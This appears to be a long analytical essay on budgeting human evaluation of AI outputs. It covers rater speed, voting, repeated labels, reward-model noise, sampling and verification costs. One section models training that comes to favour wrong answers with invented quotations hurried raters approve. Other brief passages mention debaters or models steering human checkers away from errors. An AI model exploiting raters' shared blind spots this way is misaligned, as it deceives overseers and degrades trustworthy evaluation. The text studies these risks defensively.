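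Raters who agreed read about the same share of the words (58%) as those who disagreed (57%). Participants often skipped the ends of answers, especially the answers they rejected. De Langis and colleagues note that raters may read few words because they are careless or because the choice is clear-cut. A rater can reasonably stop reading when one answer turns out to be about the wrong subject.

To tell these apart, a developer needs more than the time and the verdict:

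| Additional data | Certain rater | Rater who guesses | Rater who picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy gold items, half with a longer wrong answer | Nearly all right | Half right | Half right |
| The same pair later, with the sides swapped | Same choice | Same choice half the time | Same choice |
| Time on pairs that divide other raters | Longer than usual | No change | No change |
| Record of the text displayed | Enough to see the difference | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |

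Five repeated pairs would be enough to identify most guessers. A guesser has a 3% chance of matching her first choice on all five, compared with 98% for a rater whose drift is 3 on every pair. Repeats won't identify a rater who always picks the longer answer, so the developer also needs the gold items. Once a rater passes these checks, her fast verdicts are better evidence of strong preferences.

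### Long texts

The diffusion model describes decision time, but a log records total response time, which includes time spent reading. Li and colleagues assume that the extra time is constant for each person, and in their simulations, giving the algorithm this value made little difference. Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks the extra time may depend on the text.

When answers are long, reading time can hide how much longer raters take over a close choice than a clear one. Reading two 500-word answers at 238 words a minute takes about 252 seconds. If the rater then needs 10 seconds for a clear choice and 30 for a close one, the totals are 262 and 282 seconds, a difference of about 8%. Another 100 words would add about 25 seconds, more than the 20-second difference between the two choices.

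One correction is to estimate each rater's reading speed and subtract the expected reading time, but a 10% error in that estimate also amounts to about 25 seconds. Sawarni and colleagues argue that their loss tolerates small errors of this kind, but here the error can be larger than the decision time. If 10 seconds of reading are left in the recorded time for a 10-second decision, the ratio is half what it should be.

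A better correction would measure reading time directly by recording when each part of the text is on the screen. Reading and deciding would still overlap, though. The participants who skipped the ends of answers had probably decided partway through, and subtracting the time for a full reading could give them a negative decision time.

Response time also depends on where the decisive evidence appears. A rater may reject an answer in 20 seconds if its first paragraph contains a fatal error, but she may need four minutes if the same error is in the last paragraph, even though her preference is just as strong. Grouping verdicts by rater and text length doesn't correct for this. The developer would have to start timing when the rater reaches the decisive passage, which requires knowing where that passage is.

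Response times are therefore most promising when the answers are short, the choice is simple and the timer measures only that choice. For long outputs, it is probably better to get a second rater's verdict or ask raters how strong their preference is, although using these stated strengths improved the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

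## Many quick judgments or a few careful ones

With 100 paid hours, a developer can get one six-minute verdict on each of 1,000 outputs, three two-minute verdicts on each of those outputs, or one two-minute verdict on each of 3,000 outputs. The best choice depends on how much accuracy raters lose by hurrying and on whether different raters make the same mistakes.

### Voting when errors are independent

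If three raters are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Three raters who are each right 70% of the time reach 78% by voting, and five reach 84%. If raters do worse than chance, voting lowers accuracy further, so three raters who are each right 40% of the time fall to 35%.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best rater alone. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote among three raters of different ability. If the raters are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time.

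Whether several quick verdicts are better than one careful verdict depends on the accuracy curve. In the earlier invented example of Wickelgren's curve, the rater is right 74% of the time after three minutes and 84% after nine. Three such raters with three minutes each reach 83% by voting, so the two uses of nine minutes are about equally accurate. With 15 minutes in total, five quick raters reach 88%, while a single rater stays at 84% because her accuracy has already reached its asymptote.

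Splitting the time among several raters works badly when the answer is in one passage of a long text. In the coverage model, one rater who reads a 5,000-word story for 21 minutes always answers correctly. Three raters with seven minutes each can each read only a third of it, so on a two-option question each is right 67% of the time. Their majority vote is right 74% of the time if their thirds are chosen independently, but only 67% of the time if they all read the first third.

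### Items that most raters get wrong

An average accuracy of 70% can hide items on which most raters are wrong. More votes make the wrong answer more likely to win on those items:

| Accuracy of each rater | One rater | Three | Five | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every item | 70% | 78% | 84% | 100% |
| 80% on most items, 30% on a fifth of them | 70% | 76% | 79% | 80% |
| 95% on half the items, 45% on the other half | 70% | 71% | 70% | 50% |

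Hurried readers may have had this problem in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which four people answered questions about long stories in five minutes each. The table compares their votes, and those on untimed exam questions, with what a simple vote would score if errors were independent and fell evenly on the three wrong options:

| Condition | One person | Predicted vote | Actual vote | Calibration error |
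|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed reading, alone | 48.6% | 62% | 50.0% | 17 |
| Timed reading, with the model | 76.8% | 93% | 86.0% | 7 |
| Exam questions, alone | 57.2% | 74% | 66.0% | 6 |
| Exam questions, with the model | 75.4% | 92% | 78.0% | 12 |

Voting produced more than half of the predicted gain for people who read with the model and for people who took the exam alone, but less than a fifth in the other two conditions.

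Shared errors could explain this pattern. Unaided readers may have missed the same passages, while readers with the model could ask it different questions and see different quotations. On the exam questions, the model may have made people's errors more alike, because several people who couldn't check a false claim might all accept it.

Another possible explanation is that the researchers gave confident people's answers more weight, which works well only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, and voting helped most where this error was small. Chance may also have contributed, since each vote covered only 100 questions and its accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 to 5 points.

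### Very fast judgments and repeated passes

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) deliberately made workers go so fast that they could not avoid mistakes. Mechanical Turk workers watched a stream of images, each shown for a tenth of a second, and pressed the space bar when they saw a particular thing, such as a dog. People press about 0.4 seconds late, by which time several more images have passed. The researchers measured this delay in advance and used it to calculate which images each press probably referred to. Every worker saw the images in a different random order, so combining the workers' presses revealed which images they had responded to.

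*Much Ado About Time* (Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) studied a slower task. Workers watched 30-second videos of people at home and marked which of 157 activities took place. The researchers grouped the activities into 52 main questions. Some workers answered one question per viewing, so a complete pass took 52 viewings. Others answered all 52 after a single viewing, and the researchers repeated this with several workers.

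In the table, precision is the share of marked items that are correct, and recall is the share of the items workers were looking for that they found:

| Task | Slower method | Faster method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding things in images | 3 workers, 5.1 s in total | 5 workers, 0.5 s | 97% → 97% | 96% → 81% |
| Finding articles on a topic | 3 workers, 43 s | 2 workers, 4 s | 96% → 95% | 94% → 81% |
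| Finding activities in videos | One question per viewing, 7.1 min | Five passes with all the questions, 6.3 min | 83% → 81% | 67% → 85% |

On images, the faster method cut working time by a factor of ten but had lower recall. With ten workers instead of five, its recall rose to 96%, and it was still five times as fast as the slower method.

These savings depend on the task. The articles averaged 105 words, and a person reading at an ordinary speed gets through about eight in two seconds, which can be enough to recognize the topic. When Krishna and colleagues asked workers to react to images with a dog, recall was 94%, but it was only 31% when they asked for images without one. Recall reached 90% only after they slowed the stream to half a second per image. Approving a program written by an AI model is more like looking for images without a dog, because a rater has to go through the whole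 program to confirm that it has no bugs.

Quick workers also tended to miss atypical examples of what they were looking for, which made up 72% of the images they overlooked. A dataset of dogs built this way could contain many Labradors and few rare breeds.

In the video study, the faster method saved time mainly because workers didn't have to watch the same video again for each question. Watching took about 14 seconds at double speed, and each question added just over a second. A single pass with all 52 questions found fewer activities than a pass with one question per viewing (45% compared with 56% in a first test), but it took 1.1 minutes instead of 8.6. The researchers therefore had time for several passes, and they counted an activity as present if any worker marked it.

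Workers still missed some of the same activities. Three passes found 76.7% of all activities and five found 85.3%, compared with the roughly 91% that five would have found if the misses had been independent. Counting every mark also lets in more false ones, and precision fell from 83.8% with three passes to 81.2% with five.

The advantage of asking many questions at once grew with video length. A developer whose raters must read a long text could ask each rater several questions about it before bringing in the next. But more effort per question did not always help. When Sigurdsson and colleagues made workers answer yes or no to every question instead of ticking what they had seen, the task took longer and recall fell from 63% to 56%.

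### Another label or another item

A developer who trains a model on raters' judgments can also use extra hours to label new items. Sheng and colleagues compared the two choices on 12 existing datasets. They hid the true labels, simulated raters with a fixed accuracy, and trained a decision tree on the resulting labels.

In an experiment on a mushroom dataset that started with 100 examples and raters who were right 60% of the time, getting more labels for the same examples improved a decision tree more than labeling new examples did. With 50 examples and raters who were right 80% of the time, labeling new examples worked better. Repeated labels help most when the labels are poor and the model already has enough examples that one more adds little.

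Repeated labels help even more when examples are expensive. When preparing an example cost three times as much as labeling it and raters were 60% accurate, five labels per example did better than one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. AI outputs usually cost almost nothing to produce, but a second rater still has to read an output from the beginning. A repeated verdict therefore costs about as much as a verdict on a new output, unless specialists have to write the prompts.

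Developers don't have to repeat every label. Sheng and colleagues collected extra labels for examples on which both the existing labels and the trained models were uncertain. Average accuracy across the 12 datasets was 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when they spread the extra labels evenly. Choosing examples only by how mixed their labels were worked badly in the long run, because it ignored examples whose first few labels agreed but were wrong. If raters are 60% accurate and the two possible answers are equally likely, three matching labels are wrong 23% of the time.

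Collecting only one label per example becomes more attractive if a developer can identify the better raters. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, trained an image classifier on all workers' labels, estimated each worker's accuracy from how often the worker agreed with the classifier, and then retrained it with more weight on the better workers' labels. Their theory favors one label per example when workers are at least 82.5% accurate. In their experiments, which included real workers' labels for everyday photographs, one label was best even at much lower accuracy. In one simulation, however, up to five labels per example still helped when a standard method was used to estimate workers' accuracy. If most workers share an error, the classifier can learn it, and the new method then overestimates those workers' accuracy.

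Developers who only want to measure a model's average score have a simpler calculation. If true scores vary between items with standard deviation σ₁, and one rating adds random error with standard deviation σ₂, the average over N items with K ratings each has a variance of

σ₁²/N + σ₂²/(NK).

With 1,000 ratings and both standard deviations equal to 1, the standard error is 0.045 with one rating per item and 0.077 with five. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a similar pattern in real ratings, where single ratings gave more stable results than double ratings of half as many documents. However, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports cases in which as many as 100 responses per item made comparisons more reproducible. The findings may differ because the second paper considers how much responses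 vary on each item, which can't be measured from a single rating.

### Repeated labels for reward models

Nobody seems to have trained two reward models on the same number of human verdicts, one on repeated labels for the same pairs and the other on labels for new pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives some idea of how much random error repeated labels could remove. Ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If they had stable preferences and made independent errors, each choice matched the person's real preference about 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

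Reward models can tolerate a lot of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark when a quarter of its training labels were random and 0.757 when half were. Its score fell to about chance, 0.532, only when all the labels were random. Random labels lowered scores more on reasoning and difficult conversations than on safety, so repeated verdicts may be more useful for those two categories.

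Adding more pairs also has limits. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved a reward model, while curated pairs improved it steadily. Each human label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. The curation involved more than repeated labeling, so the result shows that better data helps, but not that a second verdict is the best way to get it.

A developer also has to decide how many raters to hire. According to *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), a small group of raters leaves an error that more examples from the same people can't remove. Hiring more raters reduces the influence of any one person's habits, but it doesn't remove habits that nearly everyone shares.

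### Why training exploits shared errors

Suppose a share P of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B, and hurrying makes raters press the wrong button at random with probability e. The share who choose A becomes

e + (1 − 2e)P.

If P is 90% and e is 20%, A still wins 74% of the comparisons. With enough data, the reward model learns that A is better but underestimates by how much.

A shared error affects some kinds of answer more than others, and more data teaches the reward model that error more precisely. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of them. Another 28% are ordinary wrong answers, of which raters approve 20%. The remaining 2% are wrong answers supported by an invented quotation, and hurried raters approve 90% of these. If each round of training makes every kind of answer more or less common in proportion to its approval rate, the mix changes as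 follows:

| Rounds of training | Correct | Ordinary wrong answers | Wrong answers with an invented quotation | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 28% | 2% | 25% |
| 5 | 95% | Under 0.1% | 5% | 89% |
| 20 | 77% | About 0% | 23% | 90% |
| 40 | 24% | About 0% | 76% | 90% |

Training first improves the model by removing ordinary errors, then replaces correct answers with convincing wrong ones. Developers usually limit how far training can change a model, which may prevent the later stages, but the false positive rate has already more than tripled after five rounds.

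Voting does little to stop raters from approving answers with invented quotations. The majority of three raters would approve 90% of the correct answers and 97% of the answers with an invented quotation. One rater with enough time to look up the quotation could reject the answer, so one careful judgment is more useful for these answers than any number of quick ones.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that do safety research, whose remaining mistakes would tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. The UK AI Security Institute points out a related weakness of debate in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Trained debaters could steer toward questions that people get wrong, even if such questions are rare in ordinary use. Asking more people can correct random errors but not systematic ones,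 which have to be avoided by asking different questions.

Some consistent biases are fairly harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a systematic shift in how raters used the scale hardly affected the reward model. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) used comparisons, about a quarter of them wrong, to train a program to land a simulated spacecraft. For one version of the method, independent errors cut the average score from 262 to 70, while a bias toward one position on the screen cut it only to 250. A position bias cancels out if each answer is equally likely to appear on either side, but a preference for invented quotations doesn't, because it always favors the same kind of answer.

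A developer can check whether quick raters make the same errors by collecting both quick and careful verdicts on a sample of outputs. Suppose 200 outputs each get three quick verdicts and one careful verdict from a rater with access to the sources. If quick verdicts differ from the careful one 25% of the time and their errors are independent, all three should be wrong on about three outputs (0.25³ × 200). If all three are wrong on twenty, the developer should find out what those outputs have in common before buying more quick verdicts.

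## Labeling budgets for long and complex outputs

At $20 an hour, a 90-second comparison costs 50 cents, so a developer can buy 50,000 of them for $25,000. If each comparison takes an hour, 50,000 of them cost $1 million, and $25,000 buys only 1,250. With experts at $100 an hour, the same $25,000 buys 250. These figures cover only wages, not recruitment, training or the data vendor's share.

Measuring a model may require only 250 comparisons. If they are independent, the margin of error on how often experts prefer one model to another is about six percentage points. It falls to about three points with 1,250 comparisons and to under half a point with 50,000. But collecting more quick comparisons doesn't remove the errors that hurried raters share. A reward model is harder to train on this budget because it has to learn from many kinds of prompts, and 250 comparisons would leave most of them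 out.

### What careful grading has taken

An hour per comparison is realistic for professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations that called for outputs such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Experts in each occupation read the request and any reference files, then ranked unlabeled work by models and by a human professional. Comparisons took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes the first time an expert graded a task, probably because the request and files were still new.

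For each model, three experts graded each of three attempts at 220 tasks, for a total of 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours of work. At the median wages that Patwardhan and colleagues used, which work out to about $47 an hour, grading one model cost at least $94,000. They note that people this experienced probably cost more. Even with this much time, two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons. An automated grader agreed with the experts on 66%, but the researchers do not consider it a full substitute.

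Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, asked 51 practicing lawyers to evaluate AI-written legal work, such as counterarguments to a brief or an analysis of a contract. They encouraged the lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation, although some of the source documents ran to more than 100 pages. At 300 words a page, a lawyer who reads 238 words a minute would get through about 16% of a 100-page document in 20 minutes, with no time left for the AI's work. The instructions allowed lawyers to skim or search instead.

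Most lawyers used far less than 20 minutes. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 had written three versions, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. On some tasks, lawyers scored each version against a rubric, a detailed list of criteria. On others, they compared the versions in pairs:

| Method | Median time per evaluation | Intended better version came out ahead |
|---|---|---|
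| Rubric | 4.7 minutes | 54% |
| Comparison | 1.9 minutes | 67% |

Chance would give 50%, so the slower method was barely better than guessing. But the lawyers may have compared quickly by relying on length, since the version meant to be better was longer in 99.3% of pairs. To test this, Yang and colleagues replaced the weaker version in 300 pairs with a new one that was longer than the excellent version, and asked lawyers who had judged the original pairs to judge the new ones. The share who chose the excellent version fell from 70% to 44%. They estimate that length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance. Some of this effect may be justified, because thorough legal work tends to be longer and the rewriting may have improved the weaker versions.

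The times suggest that many lawyers did not read everything. Judging from the typical differences in length, the three versions of a task totaled very roughly 4,400 words, which would take about 18 minutes to read, but three comparisons at the median time take less than six minutes.

The lawyers spent 242 hours on 3,069 evaluations. Yang and colleagues value this time at $48,500, or about $16 per evaluation, though many of the lawyers worked for free. If every evaluation had taken the full 20 minutes, the total would have been 1,023 hours, worth about $205,000 at the same average rate.

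Experts also have to help write the standard that graders apply. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI can replicate AI research, and the researchers who wrote the original papers helped validate each rubric. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye say in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that this takes more work than most standard benchmarks. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

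### Getting more from each minute

Raters can save time if someone else finds the relevant passage. Rybak, Przybyła and Ogrodniczuk (2022), in *PolQA*, had 16 people match Polish quiz questions to Wikipedia passages that answer them. Sometimes they searched for a passage themselves, and sometimes they only checked one that software had found:

| Task | Time per passage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
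| Searching for a passage | 75.5 s | 88.7% | 96.6% |
| Checking a located passage | 13.6 s | 89.9% | 95.8% |

Checking was more than five times as fast as searching and about equally accurate. The time saved per relevant passage was smaller, because only 38% of the passages chosen by the software answered the question, compared with 89% of those that people found. Each relevant passage therefore took about 36 seconds of checking or 85 seconds of searching. The software found a relevant passage for 77% of the questions, while people found one for 90%. It also favored passages that repeated the question's words, which Rybak and colleagues warn can bias a dataset.

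If a long report makes 100 claims and cites a short passage for each, a rater working at these speeds could check the cited passages in 23 minutes. Searching for the evidence would take over two hours. But checking cited passages won't reveal contrary evidence that the model left out.

A model can also write a critique that lists possible errors for the rater to check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites 2022 research by Saunders and others in which such critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Suppose a 30,000-word report contains one serious error. A rater who reads for 20 minutes has about a 16% chance of reaching it. If a critique lists ten suspicious passages and has a 60% chance of including the error, she can spend two minutes on each passage and raise her chance to 60%, provided she recognizes the error.

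The other 40% of errors are then harder to catch, because she spends all her time on the list. The critic may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the report, especially if the two are similar. False objections also use up her time, and she may accept a persuasive one. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics reduced false positives only where they were better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues also cite a fact-checking study in which explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

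Researchers can also break the work into parts. In the 2021 project on summarizing books, a model summarized short passages, then summarized those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. Raters could then judge one step at a time.

This doesn't save time if raters check every step. A book that takes 12 hours to read has about 290 passages at 2.5 minutes each. Reading each passage and spending another 1.5 minutes comparing two summaries of it would take 19 hours, not counting the time to check the higher-level summaries. The saving comes from training the model on a sample of steps and relying on it to do the others equally well. Several raters can also share the work, so nobody has to read the entire book.

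Raters who see only one step can miss errors that come from earlier steps. If a passage summary names the wrong murderer, a chapter summary that repeats the name will look correct to someone who compares it only with the passage summaries. Separate verdicts are also hard to combine. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each person saw one step of an argument. Together they flagged some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

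Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. In 2024 research that Zhang and colleagues cite, people with little time found a model's solutions easier to check after it had been trained against a weaker verifier.

### Checking a sample

When there is too little time to check a whole output, a rater can check some of its parts. Suppose exactly one part contains an error, every part is equally likely to be the one, and the rater always notices an error in a part she checks. If she checks a fraction f of the parts, her chance of finding the error is f. If there are k errors in independently chosen parts, her chance of finding at least one is

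1 − (1 − f)^k.

The result depends heavily on where the errors are:

| Problem in the output | Chance of finding it, 16% checked | Chance of finding it, 50% checked |
|---|---|---|
| One error | 16% | 50% |
| Five errors in independently chosen parts | 58% | 97% |
| Five errors in the same part | 16% | 50% |
| A contradiction between two parts | About 3% | About 25% |

In a financial model, for example, all the errors might be on one worksheet that uses the wrong exchange rate. A rater who checks only other worksheets will miss them. Contradictions are even harder to find. A trial might have 200 patients in one section of a report and 2,000 in the calculations in another. Each section can look correct on its own, so the rater has to check both. If she checks a fraction f of the report, the chance that she checks both is roughly f².

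Sampling is therefore much better for measuring a model than for approving a single output. If a developer checks 16% of the parts in each of 1,000 reports, the average error rate will be a good estimate of how often the model makes a mistake in a part. But a report with one error still has an 84% chance of passing.

After the model has finished its output, the developer should randomly choose which parts raters check, so that training can't leave errors mostly in the parts that raters tend to skip.

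Triage improves on a random sample by sending raters first to the parts most likely to be wrong. Suppose an automatic screen flags 10% of the parts, and these contain 60% of the errors. A rater with time to check 16% of the parts can check all the flagged ones and a random 6.7% of the rest, which raises her chance of finding a single error from 16% to 63%. But if the screen never flags that kind of error, her chance falls to 6.7%. A developer who checked only the flagged parts would never discover that the screen was missing such errors.

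The developer can divide a budget between outputs in the same way. With $25,000, it could buy 20,000 comparisons of 90 seconds for $10,000 and spend the other $15,000 on 750 one-hour comparisons. Most of the long comparisons could go to outputs where mistakes would be serious or where quick raters disagreed. Some should go to outputs chosen at random, including ones that every quick rater approved.

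### When raters make mistakes in their checks

Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption, made so far, that the rater notices every error she looks at. In their method, a person questions a language model about a claim and checks selected details. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

One of their examples is a conference schedule that an AI model says has no conflicts. An organizer lists everything that has to hold, for instance that no speaker is in two sessions at once, and checks items from the list at random. If there are J items and she carries out each check correctly with probability c, a schedule with one conflict passes each check with probability at most

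1 − c/J.

With 100 items and c = 0.9, a bad schedule passes a single random check up to 99.1% of the time. Keeping the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5% takes more than 300 passed checks. With only 20 checks, that chance could be as high as 83%. Checking each of the 100 items once would catch the conflict 90% of the time.

Extra checks can also make her reject a good schedule. Suppose she notices a conflict 90% of the time when she draws the relevant item, and wrongly reports a conflict on 1% of the other items:

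| Random checks | Schedule with one conflict accepted | Schedule without conflicts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 82% |
| 100 | 15% | 37% |
| 157 | 5% | 21% |

By the time she accepts only 5% of the bad schedules, she is rejecting nearly four-fifths of the good ones. If a second person had to confirm each reported conflict, and the two made independent mistakes, 96% of the good schedules would pass, but it would take 364 checks to reduce the share of bad schedules accepted to 5%.

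Some tasks allow much more powerful checks. To check that matrices A and B multiply to give C, a person can choose a random list of zeros and ones, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C fails the check at least half the time. Each check combines entries from the whole matrix, while each check of the schedule covers only one item. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one full multiplication, using the same total effort. Under their assumptions about how often people make mistakes, the five checks accept a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the full multiplication. But they accept a right answer slightly less often (at least 91%, compared with 94%).

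In this example, breaking up a review helps because each small check is easy enough that a person does it correctly about 99% of the time. The reliability figures are invented, and nobody has tested whether people can reach them. Fatigue could lower reliability as a review goes on.

The person may also want to follow up on suspicious answers instead of always checking at random. Zhang and colleagues allow this if she keeps a fixed probability of a random check in each round. Each passed check then provides weaker evidence, but the model can't steer her away from a problem by controlling the conversation.

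### Cheap outputs and expensive checks

Generating a long output costs much less than paying someone to read it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a price of $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. At that price, a 30,000-word report of about 40,000 tokens costs $1.60 to write, or $16 if the model uses ten times as many tokens while working on it. A person needs 126 minutes to read the report once, which costs $42 at $20 an hour or $210 at $100 an hour.

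Cheaper models do little to reduce the total cost. If the $1.60 for writing the report fell to 16 cents, the total, including a $20-an-hour rater to read it, would fall by only 3%. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. As text gets cheaper to produce, people can order more of it, and they then have more to check.

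Patwardhan and colleagues calculate how much checking reduces the time that AI saves. Suppose an expert asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the task herself if the result is worse than a human professional's. If M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time the expert needs for the task and w the model's chance of beating the human professional, then

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H.

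On average, the tasks took people 404 minutes and a review took 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the comparisons, so the expected time is 360 minutes. A model that works 90 times as fast as a person therefore makes the whole process only 1.12 times as fast:

| Model | Share of comparisons won | Speed-up without review | With one attempt and review | With repeated attempts and reviews |
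|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

With GPT-4o, experts would have finished sooner by doing everything themselves. With one attempt, a model saves time only if its win rate exceeds about 28%. Newer models should save more, but if reviews still took 109 minutes, even a model that always won would make the process only about 3.6 times as fast. Reviews would probably get shorter as experts became familiar with a task. The calculation also assumes that experts recognize bad work, though they often disagreed with each other, and it leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing work, they rated about 3% of it catastrophic.

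In science too, validation has become a bottleneck, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which is based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. It says the biggest question for policymakers and funders is how to validate the many AI-generated ideas it expects, and that peer review will need help to keep up. Many of these ideas have to be tested by experiment, so a reader can't settle them by thinking for longer.

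### When a machine can do the checking

When a computer can check outputs, longer ones don't have to take more human time to check. A proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, can check a proof too long for anyone to read. Tests can also check parts of a program, though passing them doesn't show that the program works on every input.

Computers can also produce gold labels for questions about long texts. *SciTrek* (Li, Gurung and colleagues, 2025) uses collections of scientific articles totaling up to a million tokens. The researchers wrote 387 templates for database queries, such as one that finds the largest number of authors on any article. Running the queries answered more than 21,000 questions without anyone having to read the articles. By comparison, experts wrote the questions and answers for LongBench v2, which has 503 questions. SciTrek's questions cover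 only titles, authors and references, so they can't show whether a model has understood an article's argument.

When a computer checks the work, people have to make sure it is checking the right thing. Zhang and colleagues point out that a formal theorem may not match the original claim, in which case even a correct proof establishes something else. Li and colleagues faced the same risk when a language model turned their queries into ordinary questions, so they had the questions translated back into queries to confirm that the meaning had not changed.

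A specification can be short and still be wrong. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list and requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a computer could prove it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. A person can read that rule in seconds, but may need much longer to notice that it is missing. Experts could take days to find the missing rules for a hospital's scheduling software or a bank's payment system, even if a computer checks every line of the program.
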